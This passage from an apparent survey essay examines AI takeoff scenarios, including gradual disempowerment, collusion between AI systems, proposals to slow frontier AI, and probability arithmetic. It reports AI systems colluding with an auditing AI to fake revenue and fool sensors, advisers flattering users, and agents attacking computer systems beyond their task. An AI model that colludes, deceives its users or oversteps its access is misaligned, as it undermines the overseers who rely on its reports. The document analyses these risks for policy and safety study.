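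The slow scenarios also depend on misalignment being neither too easy nor too hard to fix. If every correction worked, people would end up with aligned AI, and if none did, repeated accidents would probably persuade them to slow down. The danger is greatest when corrections work on weaker AI, giving people the confidence to hand over more power, and then stop working. In the scenario with faked results, a factory's AI and the AI that audits it conspire to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion, which works until the AI is capable enough to fool the sensors too.

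Anthropic's response to its models' break-ins in 2026 fits this pattern so far, since its newer models did better in simulations. But they would also have done better if such corrections were going to keep working, so we can't tell from this result whether they will.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that this middle level of alignment would last. He imagines people assigning millions of superintelligent AI systems to solve alignment. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, they could build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. Otherwise, they would probably be sabotaging the work, or people would notice that it was going badly. This is a good reason to doubt that mild misalignment would last for decades. It is less convincing for the takeoff itself, because superintelligence by definition arrives only at the end. Until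 then, weaker AI would have to do the work, and people might become dependent on it before it solved alignment.

### Rival AI factions

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines how control might change hands in the gradual takeoff that Davidson's compute-centric model forecasts. Most of the events in his scenario happen within three or four years, which is slow by the two-year convention, and no AI gets far ahead of the others.

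Alexander thinks people might hand over much of the economy to AI even if they suspected its aims were slightly wrong. Medieval lords, similarly, didn't need their serfs to love them, as long as the serfs kept working and the lords could defeat any challenger. The arrangement becomes dangerous when AI systems grow stronger than the people who rely on them.

With luck, people could survive that change. If there were many AI systems with different aims, they might all prefer to keep a common system of law that might continue to protect people. Alexander compares this to the position of Native Americans in the modern United States, who lost most of their land and power but have legal rights. Kokotajlo, whom he consulted, gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

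The figure is low partly because the AI systems might not be very diverse. Alexander expects three to ten companies to train the leading models, and all copies of one model might share its deepest aims. The AIs would then form a few large factions, each with little internal need for laws that protect minorities. The factions could make treaties with each other and leave people out. People could try to deter an attack by threatening enough damage to outweigh its benefits, but this threat would weaken as AI took over more of the economy and the armed forces.

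Slow takeoff allows some responses that a sudden takeover would not. Alexander suggests offering an amnesty to any AI that admits to being misaligned, with a reward such as its own data centre. An AI that could hope only for a minor place in some faction might accept, though one that could seize the world would have no reason to. Researchers could then learn what had gone wrong in the AI's training and withdraw other copies. Kokotajlo worries that people would break the agreement, or that the AI would expect them to, since the AI would have no legal way to enforce it.

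Alexander also explains why people who saw the danger might not stop. Native leaders knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader who was losing a war might still offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the other side would then need help from the French. Similarly, the United States and China might each put AI into a few important roles to gain an advantage over the other, and put off the question of its aims.

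### When every AI obeys its user

The scenarios so far involve AI with the wrong aims. In *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and they don't think aligning each AI with its developers' intentions would be enough to prevent it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all the work and a government got its revenue by taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could change too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch. Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing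 workers could use their money to influence both the laws and the voters.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" can still mean only a few years. But the process could also be slow enough that nobody would feel much poorer at any point. Suppose people own 90% of the world's wealth and their wealth grows by 20% a year, while AI systems control the other 10% and theirs grows by 40%. People's share falls to 66% after ten years and 29% after twenty. By then people are 38 times as rich as when they started, so it might be hard to persuade them that anything is wrong.

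Davidson objects to the assumption that AI would own wealth. If people own all the capital, all the income goes to people even when nobody has a job. Well-aligned AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any AI that did earn wages. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners and officials. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, could lose power by accident if they had honest superintelligent advisers. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

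Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of an institution often has little real power over it. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. An AI that served a government as an institution might similarly leave its leaders with little to do except formally approve decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because England's kings lost much of their power through war and revolution rather than through a gradual process that nobody noticed. Davidson's objection seems stronger for the few people at the top, who would have both the means and the motive to keep control, and gives little reassurance to everyone else.

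The four-way scheme classifies the AI, not what happens to society, so gradual disempowerment doesn't belong entirely in one cell. It depends on what the AI systems are doing:

- If each AI reliably does what its user intends, and people lose influence because of how all these choices add up, the AI is aligned. The case belongs under slow takeoff with aligned AI, even though it ends in an AI takeover.
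- If AI advisers flatter their users or hide the long-term costs of following their advice, against what those users intend, the AI is unaligned. Many of the more convincing versions are of this kind.
- If an AI serves an institution and would ignore or resist the people entitled to change its instructions, it is also unaligned, however faithfully it follows the institution's old goals.

This classification puts a disaster in the same cell as the best outcomes, but the alternative, calling AI unaligned whenever society goes badly, would make aligned AI safe by definition. It would also hide a practical difference. Better training could fix the flattering adviser, but if every AI were already obedient, fixing the problem would require changes to laws, ownership or political institutions.

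### Whether people would notice and stop it

The main objection to all the slow scenarios is that people would see what was happening and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would limit it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

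Davidson adds that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has begun, and could use AI to help solve it. Everyone would have a reason to act if they were all about to lose power.

This objection makes it unlikely that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but their resistance could fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička describes forces that would work against people resisting AI. AI companies, their employees and the many businesses that depended on them could form a powerful bloc in favour of more AI. Early choices can also become very hard to reverse, as railway companies found once they had laid thousands of miles of track to one gauge. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, which could end with people in control or with AI more firmly established.

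People may also disagree about what the evidence shows. In the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson could construct, many people prefer AI that plays down the danger. Some still choose honest AI, but the others see its warnings as an attack on their way of life. The evidence doesn't lead to action, even though all of it is public.

Even if people did agree, withdrawing the AI would mean losing the work it does. If AI did 5% of a country's work, withdrawing it might cost about as much as a severe recession. If it did 60%, the country might not have enough trained people to run its hospitals and power grid. Christiano made a similar point on AXRP (2021), saying that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other workforce to turn to. The AI could also stop people from reversing the change, and most of those doing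 the work would oppose a reversal.

People could replace a faulty model with an older one or a competitor's, which would be much less disruptive than withdrawing all AI at once. This works if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. But if every company trains its AI to score well on similar measures, all the models may have learned to suppress complaints or hide bad results, and replacing one with another would change very little.

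The objection that people would correct misaligned AI during a slow takeoff is much stronger early in the takeoff than late. While people still do most of the work, a visible failure could lead to a ban, a recall or a better training method without severe disruption. Several years later, the same failure might lead only to a small correction. A slow, unaligned takeoff becomes likely if serious faults stay hidden until people depend on AI, or if competition stops people from acting on the faults they find earlier. Both conditions seem plausible but not certain.

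People could improve their chances by making it easier to stop using AI, for example by training enough staff to run essential services without it. Christiano thought reducing dependence on a large scale might be very expensive. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so some places might stay less dependent without planning to. Those places would then have to resist pressure to catch up.

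## Slow takeoff with aligned AI

A slow takeoff could lead to aligned AI if progress proved difficult and people used the extra years well, or if they held AI back until they knew how to make it safe. In 2026, employees and heads of leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown because AI was starting to speed up its own development.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Takeoff might be slow regardless of what anyone chooses, because research could run short of compute for experiments or have to wait for new chip factories. In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 40% chance that takeoff would last at least three years or never reach superintelligence.

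Other people expect AI to change the world slowly because adoption takes time. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. They cited a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

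Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people could keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. An AI would have to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation let it make important ones. Audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access would add protection, as they do in computer security. They relied less on training a model to behave well, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

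Narayanan and Kapoor's view only partly fits slow takeoff with aligned AI. They doubted that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, was a useful idea, so much of what they predicted is closer to no takeoff. They also expected people to control AI whether or not it was aligned in the strict sense.

By late 2026, the claim that AI adoption would be slow had held up fairly well, since US productivity was still growing at an ordinary rate. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which counts against the expectation that AI itself would progress steadily.

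The security incidents of 2026 were a problem for the argument about control because the Claude models that broke into real companies had internet access through a configuration error, not a decision to trust them with it. Ordinary security practice could have prevented the error, though, so the incidents mainly suggest that companies don't always use the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Slow adoption could make a slow takeoff safer, because people who barely depended on AI could withdraw a faulty model more easily. But slow adoption would not give researchers more time if takeoff inside the AI companies was fast.

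### Altman's safest quadrant

In a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed was a short timeline to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) and a slow takeoff. They thought a slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. They also thought short timelines would make it easier for AI projects to coordinate, and would probably make takeoff slower because there would be less unused compute (a "compute overhang").

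Unused compute can make takeoff much more sudden. Suppose somebody discovers how to build an AI researcher that needs 100 chips to run. A company with 100,000 chips could run 1,000 of them. If the discovery came ten years later, and the company's stock of chips had doubled every year, it could run about a million at once without waiting for new chips.

This example assumes that chips pile up while one crucial idea is missing. If AI instead improves steadily as companies use more compute, they will use new chips as they arrive, and a later takeoff won't necessarily start with more unused chips. Short timelines might even leave more room for a jump, since companies that had spent only a fraction of what they could afford could still expand quickly. The argument therefore works better against a ban on AI research that leaves chip production alone than against research that takes longer.

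Critics also doubted that OpenAI was acting on the argument. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 had intensified competition between AI companies, which makes coordination harder. Altman later sought money for chip manufacturing, even though a larger supply of chips could make a takeoff faster. Some critics suspected that he had found a safety argument for something OpenAI wanted to do anyway. That suspicion is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it would not make the argument wrong.

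Altman never ruled out a fast takeoff. Even in 2023, he expected the final stages to go quickly, and thought AI projects might need to agree to slow down at critical moments. In January 2025, he said on Reddit that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that takeoff had started, but that it would be smooth and people would get used to it. By November 2026, he was proposing limits on how capable AI could become. The short timelines he hoped for now look likely, but the slow takeoff he hoped for may require a deliberate slowdown.

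### The call for pacing

Supporters of slowing the development of the most capable AI, by rule or by agreement, call this pacing. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in favour of pacing that 1,386 of them have signed, including senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories warn that AI could soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

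The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some of them have different ideas about how to proceed. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence Inc., thinks that pacing will work only if countries do it together and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the arrangements before the government gets involved.

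Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement and made a fuller case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he says, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers now have much more relevant models to study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

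Amodei was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's request for a slowdown is unusual for the head of a leading company, but he might not be the right person to set its terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei wrote. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

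### Limits on research compute

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested four ways for the United States to pace its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second is to require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to serving customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety research that it publishes (perhaps 25%). The third is to restrict which models companies may use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last is the cap on risk described earlier, which they considered the best system in principle but the hardest to run well.

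In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea of controlling compute. They proposed that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. A job that helped both safety and capability would count as capability research. Regulators, or the companies themselves, could then cap the share of compute used for capability research.

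In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capability research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The cap cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the company needs a little over a year to make up the difference.

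Larsen and Dean think this one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to make a longer-lasting arrangement. Their cap is far looser than Gan's common rule, which limits capability research to 0.06% of compute.

Deciding what counts as capability research is the hard part. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. For example, a company might collect customers' conversations and later train a model on them. The accounts they propose would list such conversations separately, because a company could otherwise get around the cap by serving customers.

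### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and set broader rules for pacing the most capable AI.

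The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days at first, though a government agency could lengthen this considerably. The company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. The wait would also give people time to examine the new model before it could influence its successor.

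A short wait has a limited effect, because the best older model is usually almost as good. If better AI doubles a company's research speed every six months, using two-month-old models reduces that speed by about a fifth. If research speed doubles every two months, the same wait halves it. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when people most need the time.

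Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These repairs could make Anthropic's AI easier to contain, but they don't align it.

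Some critics wanted Anthropic to slow down much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares its commitment to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period and most of the other principles but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without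 losing.

### Limits on capability and the White House Accord

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

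OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which comes from a model's pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Perplexity is convenient because companies can calculate it for any model that predicts text, but as Kaplan pointed out, it doesn't capture what models learn later from reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its AI much better at research.

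Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Without those details, nobody can estimate how much it would slow takeoff. Depending on how strict the standard for safeguards is, the proposal could hold AI at one level for decades or not delay it at all.

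Governments have so far asked for less than the companies have proposed. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

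The accord sets no limit on speed, but it could help with pacing later, because the evaluators who check a company's safety practices could also check its use of compute. It also does not rule out future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

### How much time the measures would buy

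The AI Futures Project's takeoff model can be used to compare some of these measures. Lifland used the group's modelling to estimate their effect on the Superhuman AI Researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
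| 15% cap on capability research compute from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and 3.5 to 5 months to top-expert-dominating AI |
| Waiting period of 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to top-expert-dominating AI and 37 days to superintelligence |
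| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Unknown until companies set the first limit |
| White House Accord | None directly |

These estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. In practice, a company might argue that each new version was not "significantly" more capable than the last and so did not have to wait.

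Delaying superintelligence lengthens takeoff by less than the full delay if some of the delay comes before takeoff begins. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait would add about one and a half to three months between the Superhuman AI Researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. Even with that added, an 18-month takeoff would still be fast by the two-year convention. A 15% cap could turn it into a slow takeoff of up to 30 months, but only if most of the extra year came after AI had begun to do most of the research.

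Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much an extra year would help alignment. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers give Amodei's view some support, but only for known faults in current models.

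The measures proposed for American companies therefore seem more likely to make a fast takeoff somewhat safer than to produce a slow one. Even so, a year's delay could be valuable if governments used it to agree on stronger measures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes the most ambitious proposal, Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay its development until 2040. Companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI companies then make AI more capable slowly and in the open. The two countries also deliberately enter a system of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that attacked the other's compute would lose its own.

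Publishing everything would make cheating easier to notice and let outside researchers look for flaws that a company had missed. It would also reduce the reward for arriving first, which is one of the main causes of racing in Gan's model. A few people would find it harder to gain control of the only superintelligence, a danger that worries the AI Futures Project almost as much as unaligned AI does. For that reason, the project does not want one careful company to win.

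Greenblatt, a co-author of the scenario, had earlier assigned the lowest risk of AI takeover to a plan with strong political will and about ten years to use. Plan A is an attempt to create those conditions. It calls itself a recommendation, not a prediction, but its account of the consequences is meant as a forecast of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

A serious objection is that the agreement might come too late. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027, two years before the agreement in the scenario. The two countries would have to either agree much sooner or slow their companies enough that an agreement in 2029 would still be in time. A 15% cap would provide only about one of those two years.

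Plan A might also help those who wanted to break it, because a secret project outside the agreement could use the published research. Such a project would still need a lot of chips, so the plan depends on governments finding and controlling those chips. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips a superintelligence needed, governments would have to find smaller and smaller projects.

Others object that waiting would delay AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure many more. Some people would die because of a delay until 2040, even though AI under Plan A would keep improving and could provide some of these benefits before then. How much delay is justified depends on how far it reduces the risk of takeover. If ten more years cut the risk from 75% to 7%, as in Greenblatt's two extreme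 cases, the delay would be easy to defend. If the risk was only 10% to begin with, the lost benefits would be a much stronger reason not to wait.

Governments' behavior over eleven years is also hard to predict. Kokotajlo, another co-author of Plan A, has a much better record on technical forecasts than on political ones. The plan shows what a slow, aligned takeoff might require, but it doesn't make one likely.

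### China and verification

If American rules slowed progress in the United States, Chinese companies would have less to copy, because they learn from American models and could also steal their designs. Lifland and colleagues therefore see some value in acting before there is an international agreement. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports further restrictions on chips.

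But a lead of about a year is too short for a slowdown of many years. A slowdown that long would need China's agreement, and restricting China's chips may make such an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants both the restrictions and an agreement, but acknowledges that it would be difficult to verify whether an authoritarian government was keeping its promises. The two countries have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though neither can use it to check how the other is using its chips.

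Strict limits on capability research need better verification than loose ones. Suppose a company hides 15% of its compute and uses it for capability research. If it already spends 64% of its compute on that research, the hidden chips increase the total by less than a quarter. If a rule caps the research at 15% of compute, the hidden chips double it. A rule strict enough to produce a slow takeoff would therefore also increase the reward for cheating.

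Auditors could probably catch large violations inside a company that gave them access to its logs and staff. A secret data centre in another country would be harder to find, especially if that country's government was protecting it. Even imperfect verification would give both sides reason to comply, however, if each could detect the other's cheating before it produced a decisive lead.

### If an agreement collapses

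Altman's argument about unused compute, which he used in favour of short timelines, is also an objection to pacing. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company that had reduced capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% could return to 64% almost immediately, increasing its research compute more than fourfold without building any new data centres. If this happened when AI was already doing most of the research, it might cause the fast takeoff that people had tried to prevent, with more chips available than if the takeoff had happened at the start.

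The danger depends on what people had learned before the agreement collapsed. Five years of safety research might be worthwhile even if the final stage of AI development were faster. But if the agreement mainly held back capability research while safety work stagnated, the delay would have achieved little and left more compute for a race. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the production of chips as well as their use, but this would make the agreement more expensive and affect many industries besides AI.

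Plan A may be less fragile than a complete pause, which became harder to sustain in Gan's example as compute accumulated. Under Plan A, companies keep making progress, so they would have less catching up to do at once if the agreement failed. The threat to destroy a cheater's compute would also discourage cheating, though it could make a false accusation very dangerous.

Forethought points out that people share power more readily before they know who will have it, which is a good reason to negotiate while the race is close. Once one country believes it could reach superintelligence first and control it, that country has more to gain by leaving an agreement, and its rivals have more reason to leave before it does.

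## Comparing the probabilities

Speed and alignment can affect each other, so they are hard to estimate separately. But comparing a fast, unaligned takeoff with a slow, aligned one requires only two numbers, assuming that a takeoff happens, is either fast or slow, and produces AI that is either aligned or unaligned.

### Why the link between speed and alignment cancels out

Every fast takeoff ends in either unaligned or aligned AI, and every aligned superintelligence comes from either a slow takeoff or a fast one:

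P(fast) = P(fast and unaligned) + P(fast and aligned)

P(aligned) = P(slow and aligned) + P(fast and aligned)

A fast, aligned takeoff counts towards both totals, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

P(fast and unaligned) − P(slow and aligned) = P(fast) − P(aligned)

A fast, unaligned takeoff is therefore more likely than a slow, aligned one exactly when a fast takeoff is more likely than aligned AI. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% and the chance of aligned AI is 50%, a fast, unaligned takeoff is 10 percentage points more likely than a slow, aligned one. The difference is the same however strongly speed and alignment are related, as three ways of filling in the cells show.

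| | Speed and alignment unrelated | Fast takeoffs mostly unaligned | Fast takeoffs mostly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, unaligned | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Fast, aligned | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Slow, aligned | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Slow, unaligned | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Lead of fast, unaligned | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The lead stays the same because the overall chances of a fast takeoff and of aligned AI are fixed. If more of the fast takeoffs are unaligned, more of the slow ones have to be aligned to keep the chance of aligned AI at 50%, so the probabilities of a fast, unaligned takeoff and a slow, aligned one rise by the same amount.

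The relation between speed and alignment still affects how likely each combination is. A fast, unaligned takeoff has a 50% chance in one column and a 10% chance in another, a large difference for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Someone who thinks fast takeoffs are less likely to be aligned, and then comes to expect a faster takeoff, should also lower their overall estimate of the chance of alignment.

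### How likely a fast takeoff has to be

Most people find it easier to judge the chance of alignment separately for fast and slow takeoffs. Let f be the chance that takeoff is fast, u the chance of unaligned AI if it is fast, and a the chance of aligned AI if it is slow. A fast, unaligned takeoff then has probability f × u, and a slow, aligned one has probability (1 − f) × a. The fast, unaligned takeoff is more likely when

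f × u > (1 − f) × a

f × (a + u) > a

f > a / (a + u)

If u and a are equal, the threshold is 50%. If speed does not affect alignment, a + u equals 1, so the threshold is a, the overall chance of aligned AI.

Two illustrative cases use figures from Lifland and colleagues' worked example and from Gan's lower-risk version of it. In the pessimistic case, 75% of fast takeoffs end in unaligned AI and 60% of slow ones end in aligned AI. The threshold is 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 44%. In the optimistic case, only 25% of fast takeoffs end in unaligned AI and 90% of slow ones end in aligned AI, so the threshold is 0.90 ÷ 1.15, or about 78%. A 60% chance of a fast takeoff lies between the two thresholds and gives these results:

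| | Pessimistic case (u = 75%, a = 60%) | Optimistic case (u = 25%, a = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, unaligned | 45% | 15% |
| Fast, aligned | 15% | 45% |
| Slow, aligned | 24% | 36% |
| Slow, unaligned | 16% | 4% |

Two people could therefore agree about speed and still disagree about which combination is more likely. Someone who gave the two cases equal weight would get a 30% chance of a fast, unaligned takeoff and a 30% chance of a slow, aligned one. In the optimistic case, a fast takeoff with aligned AI is more likely than either, at 45%.

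The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic. They are chances of catastrophe during takeoff. If some takeoffs avoid catastrophe but still produce unaligned AI, u should be higher and a lower, and both changes reduce the threshold. The figures for slow takeoffs also assume regulation based on safety cases. If a naturally slow takeoff had only a 40% chance of ending in aligned AI, the pessimistic threshold would fall from 44% to 35%.

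Requiring the AI to be adaptive as well has the opposite effect. If half of fast, unaligned takeoffs involve adaptive AI, then in the pessimistic case a fast, unaligned takeoff with adaptive AI has a 22.5% chance, slightly less than the 24% for a slow, aligned takeoff. The threshold rises to about 62%.

### Estimates of speed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey with a question close to the two-year convention. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 60% chance thirty years later. The two-year figure was also 10% in 2016 and 2022.

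A 10% chance of a fast takeoff would nearly settle the comparison in favor of a slow, aligned takeoff. Even if every fast takeoff ended in unaligned AI, a slow, aligned takeoff would be more likely as long as more than one in nine slow takeoffs ended in aligned AI. High-level machine intelligence comes later than the start of takeoff as defined here, so the same respondents might have given less than 10% to a takeoff of under two years. But "vastly better" could be a higher standard than superintelligence, in which case they might have given more.

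The respondents took seriously the feedback argument, that progress would accelerate once AI did nearly all research. Their median answer gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. But they answered in 2023, before there was much evidence of AI speeding up its own development.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems. This is a reason to doubt experts' timelines, but it is weaker evidence about the length of takeoff.

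Experts on the same panel predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best-matching scenario at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, points out that the question was about panellists' choices, though people can easily mistake the figure for a probability of fast takeoff. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording. Even a true probability of the "rapid" scenario would have concerned timelines, not the length of takeoff.

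METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a more relevant question in a small pilot study with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025). The forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This question separates the start of takeoff from what follows, though a threefold speed-up isn't necessarily a fast takeoff. At exactly three times the old pace, takeoff would last less than two years only if superintelligence were less than six years of ordinary progress away.

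### Estimates of danger

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question did not specify a speed of takeoff. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

An older survey of AI safety researchers included a question more directly about alignment. According to the campaign group PauseAI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Answers ranged from about 1% to 99%.

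Personal estimates vary just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

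Hubinger's figure covers both fast and slow takeoffs, so it can't be used as u. It is also the probability of extinction, and an unaligned AI might take control without killing everyone. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would kill everyone less than half the time. On that view, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a more than 20% chance of unaligned AI.

### Estimates that combine speed and danger

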